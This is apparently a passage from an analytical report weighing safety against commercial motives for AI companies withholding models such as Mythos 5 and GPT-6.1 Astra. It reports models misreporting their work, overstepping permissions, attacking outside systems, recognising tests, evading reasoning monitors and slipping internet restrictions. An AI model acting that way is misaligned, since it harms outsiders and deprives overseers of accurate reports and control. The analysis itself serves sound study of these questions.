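Fable 5's limit on helping people build competing frontier models, which Anthropic at first kept hidden, served both safety and commercial motives. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, which makes sense for a company that expects dangerous models within a year. But the limit also slowed down competitors in general, and few companies want to help their rivals catch up. We can't tell the motives apart from the requests affected, because either motive would have led Anthropic to limit the same ones.

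Anthropic's choice of whom to restrict is more informative about its motives. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that he had known Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for 15 years, that their companies exchanged safety ideas, and that he trusted some other developers too. If safety had been its only reason, Anthropic could have exempted developers like these, but it announced no such exemption. It may have found one hard to administer or feared accusations of favouritism, but the broader restriction was better for its business.

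The secrecy is harder to defend, whether the aim was safety or market share. Hiding the limit made it harder to get around, which would serve either aim, but it also meant that some customers would pay for the best model and unknowingly receive worse work. Anthropic expected the limit to affect very little traffic, so it had little revenue to lose by disclosing it. When customers objected, Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it, which suggests that it cared more about slowing rivals than about secrecy.

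### The export control directive

Within days of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted under its export control powers, which are normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Anthropic complied but objected publicly. The suspension did not last, and by November the company was listing prices for a successor, Mythos 5.2.

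The directive helps test one of the commercial explanations, though it is not evidence of why Anthropic restricted the model in April. If Anthropic had mainly feared the government, it should have been most cautious after the White House objected to a modest expansion that spring. Instead, it later sold a version of the model to the public. It may have believed that officials would accept Fable 5 because of the filter, but a company that mainly feared regulators would probably have waited for firmer assurances.

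Anthropic's objection is also in tension with what it had written shortly before. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which implied that they did not yet have them. When the directive arrived, Anthropic argued that the capability that prompted it was already widely available, including from GPT-5.5. Both claims can be true if the government acted over a lesser ability than the ones that made Mythos exceptional. Still, Anthropic emphasized its lead when explaining a restriction it had chosen, then described the capability as common when the government imposed one it opposed.

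### What the delay cost, by Amodei's account

On 21 October, Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). One was delaying the Mythos-class models from February until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

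The restriction delayed the release by at most 63 days, the time between the April announcement and Fable 5 going on sale. Anthropic's staff first used an early version on 24 February, 105 days before the sale. Counting from that date overstates the delay because it includes 42 days before the announcement, some of which any company would have spent testing and finishing the model.

Those nine weeks still mattered because the industry moves fast. By October, Anthropic itself said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If a lead lasts only six or eight months, losing two of them is a serious commercial cost, provided that Anthropic had enough chips to profit from those months. The short lead is also the best argument for giving defenders a head start, since they could not expect Anthropic to remain the only company with such a model for long.

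In April, Anthropic withheld both the model's hacking ability and its other capabilities, which Amodei treats as a single decision. In June, it began selling the other capabilities but kept the hacking ability for selected organisations. That choice can't be explained by a shortage of chips, and is the best evidence that Anthropic would have restricted the hacking ability even if it had had enough of them.

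The likelihood ratios from the previous section give a rough idea of how strong this evidence is. We can start from odds of 0.27 to 1, multiply by 0.8 because no rule required the restriction, by 1.5 for the outside tests and by 2.5 because access depended on use and not price. Anthropic also kept the restriction after GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos, which deserves perhaps 1.5, since the two models were not clearly equal:

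0.27 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 1.2 to 1, a probability of 0.55

This analysis leaves out Anthropic's earlier releases because they already helped set the range for AI companies. Anthropic may also have restricted the hacking ability because it feared lawsuits, a possibility the starting odds account for only roughly.

If Anthropic could not have built an adequate filter by April, it could withhold the hacking ability only by withholding the whole model. Someone seems to have got past the June version of the filter quickly, so a 70% chance that no adequate filter was possible in April seems fair. The probability that Anthropic would have withheld the whole model for safety alone is then about 0.55 × 0.7, or a little under 40%. Records of when Anthropic began work on the filter and how many chips it had set aside for an April launch could change this estimate substantially in either direction.

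## Why were GPT-6.1 Astra and the strongest internal models not released?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because people might misuse it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, blaming the model's own behaviour, which had become worse than that of the model already on sale. Both companies also have stronger models that only their staff can use, and they have said much less about why.

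### Two faults, announced the day before a conference

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted in Mint, that the new model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The model was better in other respects. It wrote well, finished more difficult tasks without help and gave up less easily.

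Sam Altman played down the faults. Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν* reports that he told CNBC the model was slightly worse on some safety tests but posed no big, frightening risk, and that OpenAI cancelled it mostly out of extra caution. He also said OpenAI had done this before. If it dropped those earlier models quietly, we have to explain both why it cancelled this one and why it announced the cancellation.

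The announcement came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the article so that nobody would expect the model there. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the decision not to release the model. Whether OpenAI was worried about safety or sales, it would rather disappoint developers before the conference than during it.

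### What the cancellation cost

OpenAI lost less by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. At DevDay it also launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra on programming, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price per token. Altman said customers had been asking for Astra to be faster and cheaper, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026). He was promoting the new model, but if he was right, Sol suited many customers better than a more intelligent Astra would have.

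The next Astra, GPT-6.2, went on sale on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so it went without an improved Astra for 17 to 47 days longer than planned. Meanwhile, it was competing with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and Reece thought the price and quality of Opus had already drawn some customers away. OpenAI therefore lost some business by cancelling the release, but probably not much for a company of its size.

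A chip shortage explains little here, though it is the main commercial explanation for the restriction of Mythos Preview. GPT-6.1 Astra would mostly have replaced GPT-6 Astra, so if it needed about as much chip time per token, OpenAI would have used roughly the same number of chips to serve either model. Withholding the update might have saved some capacity by not attracting new customers, but OpenAI was trying to attract them with other products at DevDay.

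### OpenAI's commercial reasons for caution

OpenAI had plenty of other selfish reasons to cancel. Besides the Florida lawsuit, the coming Senate hearing and the Hugging Face break-in, it had to answer for agents that had entered US and Australian government websites without permission. OpenAI apologised to Australia the day it confirmed the cancellation, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). AFP also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study the same day of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was still selling. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested cyberattacks significantly more often than two earlier models. If OpenAI had then released a successor that was worse at staying within its instructions, it would have had trouble defending that to a judge or senator.

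The following day, leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. They promised to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The meeting is a weak explanation for the cancellation. Although cancelling gave OpenAI a convenient example of self-policing, the company could have said nothing about an October launch until the meeting was over.

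OpenAI had a better reason, which was to protect trust in its own products. At DevDay it introduced Dots, agents that work continuously on a user's behalf without waiting for instructions. Few people would trust such an agent if its maker had a reputation for models that overstep and then misreport what they did. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI had also described GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model available, meaning the one that best does what people want. Worse alignment results a month later would have embarrassed the company.

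Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. Cancelling a release helps with governments but hurts with at least some investors, so the planned IPO was not clearly a reason either to release the models or to withhold them.

### Safety fault or product fault?

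Jain said that OpenAI had to find the line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". A model that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one that gets around every obstacle will sometimes get around one that was there for a good reason. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) likewise reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

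A model that misreports its work mainly harms the customer, who may rely on a job the model never finished. OpenAI would therefore want to fix this fault even if it cared only about sales.

Overstepping is different because some of the harm falls on outsiders. A customer may be happy with an agent that finishes the job by using a service it had no permission to use, even though this harms the service's owner, so the model could keep selling well for some time. Withholding a model for overstepping is therefore better evidence of a safety motive than withholding it for dishonesty, though the company also has a financial reason to avoid harming outsiders, because such incidents lead to lawsuits and investigations.

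According to Mynavi News, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often than its predecessor to obey explicit limits, to avoid unauthorised results and to admit when a search tool was not working. In the same week that it released Sol, OpenAI cancelled a model that had got worse on these kinds of behaviour. OpenAI seems to require a new model to behave at least as well as the one it replaces, but a company could set that standard for commercial reasons as well as for safety.

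To separate the two motives, we would need to find a fault that customers like but other people suffer from, then check whether OpenAI fixed it at the expense of sales. Persistence is close to being such a fault, and we can see part of OpenAI's response to it in the company's next model.

### What had changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra mainly on quality and price. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces token prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's and reports better spreadsheets, slides and scientific work.

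It also seems to have made the model more willing to stop. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide for developers warns that the model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. The guide also suggests instructions that keep the model working, so some customers evidently find this annoying, or OpenAI expected them to. Even those instructions tell the model to check before doing anything irreversible. OpenAI may have given up a little convenience for safety, but customers can recover most of it by using the suggested instructions.

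The honesty fault is more awkward for OpenAI. Its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on the blog thezvi, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the two faults OpenAI gave as reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The omissions may be much milder than the earlier deception, but outsiders cannot compare them because Jain described that deception without giving scores.

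GPT-6.2 Astra may behave worse than GPT-6 Astra with customers even where their test scores are equal. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in normal use. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground on safety. OpenAI did add protection outside the model by expanding its monitoring for misbehaviour and strengthening the containment it uses in training and testing.

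OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release something by then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These pressures could explain why OpenAI accepted a model with a known reporting fault. But 50 days may simply be how long the repair took.

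The likelihood ratios used for Mythos Preview give a rough estimate here too. We can start from the same odds of 0.27 to 1 and multiply by 0.8, because Jain referred to OpenAI's "bar" and not to a published rule that required the cancellation. OpenAI's own account that a safety concern stopped the launch deserves much less than the 10 given to internal records, particularly when the same faults would have worried its sales staff, so I would use 2:

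0.27 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.43 to 1, a probability of 0.30

So there is perhaps a 30% chance that OpenAI would have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for safety alone. Test results and meeting minutes from before 28 September could change this estimate substantially. Even if OpenAI would have done so, it gave up only a few weeks of sales of an improved model, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do if caution meant losing a year's lead.

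### Model 2 and the mathematical proofs

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model that, unlike a cancelled one, never had a launch date. In a risk report, the company described "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and wrote that it had no current plans to release the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release".

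This is neither a safety reason nor an obviously commercial one. Car makers build prototypes that they never sell, and they aren't expected to give a moral justification. An exploratory model may also lack the finishing work that customers need, in which case Anthropic was not withholding a finished product. But Model 2 was useful enough that Anthropic's staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for programming, AI agent work and producing data. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

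In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models' abilities. Anthropic could have sought credit for caution by citing either fact as its reason for keeping Model 2 internal. It did not, which makes its ordinary explanation somewhat more believable.

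Mathematical results gave the public its clearest view of what such models can do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, that had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove another of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Yeni Şafak, an unreleased OpenAI model also helped to prove hundreds of other results.

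The proofs show that the companies are not inventing their hidden models for publicity, and that a company can get a lot of publicity from a model without selling it. They do not show why the models are unreleased. Either company could have tried a model on mathematics first without believing it was dangerous, and a model can be very good at proofs but too slow, too expensive or too unfinished to sell.

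### What AI researchers expected

Some AI researchers had predicted this before it happened. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems that could help build better AI (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were in universities, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Field marked each argument in the transcripts and counted how many transcripts contained it. Claude sorted the answers to some yes-or-no questions.

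Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced programming or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things such as the company or the government.

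| Argument | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Keep internal: protect the company's competitive advantage | 12 |
| Keep internal: limited computing power | 10 |
| Keep internal: security, or stopping the capability from spreading | 6 |
| Release: financial pressure | 10 |
| Release: government intervention | 7 |

Two of the three arguments for internal use are commercial. The third is only partly about safety, since it covers both distrust of how others would use a model and fear that they would copy it and reduce its value. So fewer than a quarter of the researchers gave a reason that may have been about safety.

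These counts are weak evidence about any actual decision. The researchers were predicting what companies would do, not reporting what they had seen, and an argument that many people mention is not necessarily the one that decides the matter. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only 25 took part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, which may have favoured people already worried about such models.

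Events have also weakened some of the arguments that companies would release their best models. A startup founder in the study thought they would have to because they "need to raise another $20 billion every year". By mid-2026 Anthropic held several times that amount in cash, although a listed company still has to show its shareholders growth. Other participants expected the US government to stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves. In June 2026 it instead ordered Anthropic to take two models offline.

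### What a model is worth inside the company

One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing used internally might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. The same computing would bring in about $333,000 if used to serve customers, assuming a gross margin of 70%, roughly what outside analysts estimated for Anthropic in 2026. On these figures, computing would be worth three times as much for research as for serving customers.

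The comparison overstates the value of internal use. The participant was guessing, and the first tasks a company gives a research model are probably the most valuable, so the return should fall as it adds chips. The company also saves money on salaries only if it would otherwise have hired those people. Beyond some point, an additional chip earns more serving customers than it does when used internally.

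A company can sell a model and still use it for its own research, as Anthropic does with the Mythos class. Withholding the model helps the company commercially only by freeing the chips that customers would have used and by preventing rivals from speeding up their own research with it. Anthropic partly addressed the problem of rivals' use when it sold Fable 5 but limited the help it gave to people building competing models. If such limits work well, protecting a research lead becomes a weaker reason to withhold a whole model.

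A company can also profit indirectly from a model it never sells. Another participant expected companies to keep a large base model to themselves and distil it into cheaper models for customers. The company would then collect much of the revenue without paying to serve the large model or letting rivals query it. To judge how much revenue a company gives up by withholding a model, we need to know how much of that model's ability it sells through the cheaper ones.

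For models that are especially good at AI research, a sufficient commercial motive is therefore much more likely than the 0.40 assumed earlier. If that probability is 0.80, a company's decision to withhold a strong model barely raises the probability that it had a safety motive.

### The employees' warning and the companies' replies

On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. The sources said staff had found the systems difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

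Some employees thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One option was to give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics, according to Business Today. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

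The report is good evidence that fear is widespread inside both companies, because so many sources would be hard to coordinate and employees who own shares gain little by alarming investors. It is weaker evidence of why any particular model is unreleased. The sources were anonymous, worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and the employees who are afraid may not be the ones who decide what to release.

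OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Outsiders can't hold either company to its reply, because neither reply names a model or a condition that they could check later. Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is true, and it weakens the case for treating internal use as a sacrifice for safety, including Anthropic's own use of Model 2.

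### The risk that stays inside

Keeping a model internal reduces some dangers more than others. If a company fears that criminals will use the model to break into computers, keeping it internal removes most of the risk, apart from theft and dishonest employees. If the company fears the model's own behaviour, much of the risk remains. Many of the publicly known incidents of 2026 involved models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the article in Mint. For example, OpenAI's internal agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company.

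Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. This implies a lower bar for internal use, and there are sensible reasons for one. Staff can watch a model more closely than customers can, and they have to run it to find its faults. But the company gets all the benefit of the lower bar, while people outside it bear some of the risk and have no say in it.

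A company's internal use of a dangerous model is thus a better test of its motives than whether it sells the model. A company that sincerely fears a model's behaviour should also limit its own use, which means giving up some of the research advantage. For example, a week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, which did not include Astra. An agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, which OpenAI's monitors caught within 15 minutes.

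The pause lasted perhaps seven or eight weeks, until shortly before 17 November, and OpenAI resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause delayed OpenAI's research and future products, and customer complaints can't explain it because no customers had the models. OpenAI was under legal and political pressure at the time and publicised the pause, so this doesn't prove it acted out of conscience either. But I think the pause is stronger evidence of real concern than the cancellation, which left OpenAI with a very similar model to sell.

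Anthropic had made a different choice in August. According to Axios, it was not slowing development broadly, even as it raised its estimate of the risk. It may have judged correctly that a risk it still rated "low" did not justify a pause. Its staff continued to use Model 2 for programming and data generation, and Anthropic kept whatever research advantage the model gave it.
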